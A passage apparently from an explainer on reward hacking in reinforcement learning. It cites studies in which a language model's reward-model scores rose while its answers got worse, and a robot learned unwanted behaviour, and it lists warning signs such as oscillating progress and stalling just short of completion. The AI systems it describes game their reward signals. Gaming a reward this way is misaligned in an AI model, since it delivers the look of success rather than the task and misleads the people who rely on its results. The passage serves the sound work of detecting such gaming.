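The held-back measure also has to count the right things. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small language model on a reward model's scores while another model compared its answers with those of the starting version. The scores kept rising while the trained model won a smaller share of the comparisons. Strengthening the penalty for departing from the starting model, or capping the reward, lowered the scores and improved the win rate. The win rate was enough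 to expose that problem, but in the drawer task the true success rate went up, and only a separate count of wrong drawers showed what else the robot was learning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly tracks a "newly rewarded failure rate" as well as the gap between the reward and the truth.

### Signs to watch

Each of these has innocent explanations, so it is a reason to watch recordings of the robot and not proof of hacking.

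- **Reward rises while progress stays flat.** This is the cleaning robot's pattern. It is most informative when the progress ratings play no part in the reward.
- **Progress rises and falls repeatedly.** Add up all the rises in an attempt and compare the total with the final rating. Someone who gets to 40, starts again and finishes has a total of 140 for a final 100. An arm that swings between 50 and 75 twenty times has a total of over 500 and still ends at 75.
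- **Attempts stall just below completion.** The last step may simply be hard. It is more suspicious if the robot used to finish and now waits at 80 or 90 until time runs out, particularly if it gets paid for the level of its rating.
- **Ratings part from independent measures of the outcome.** Compare them on fresh attempts throughout training, and count each kind of failure separately, since a rising success rate can hide one that is growing just as fast.
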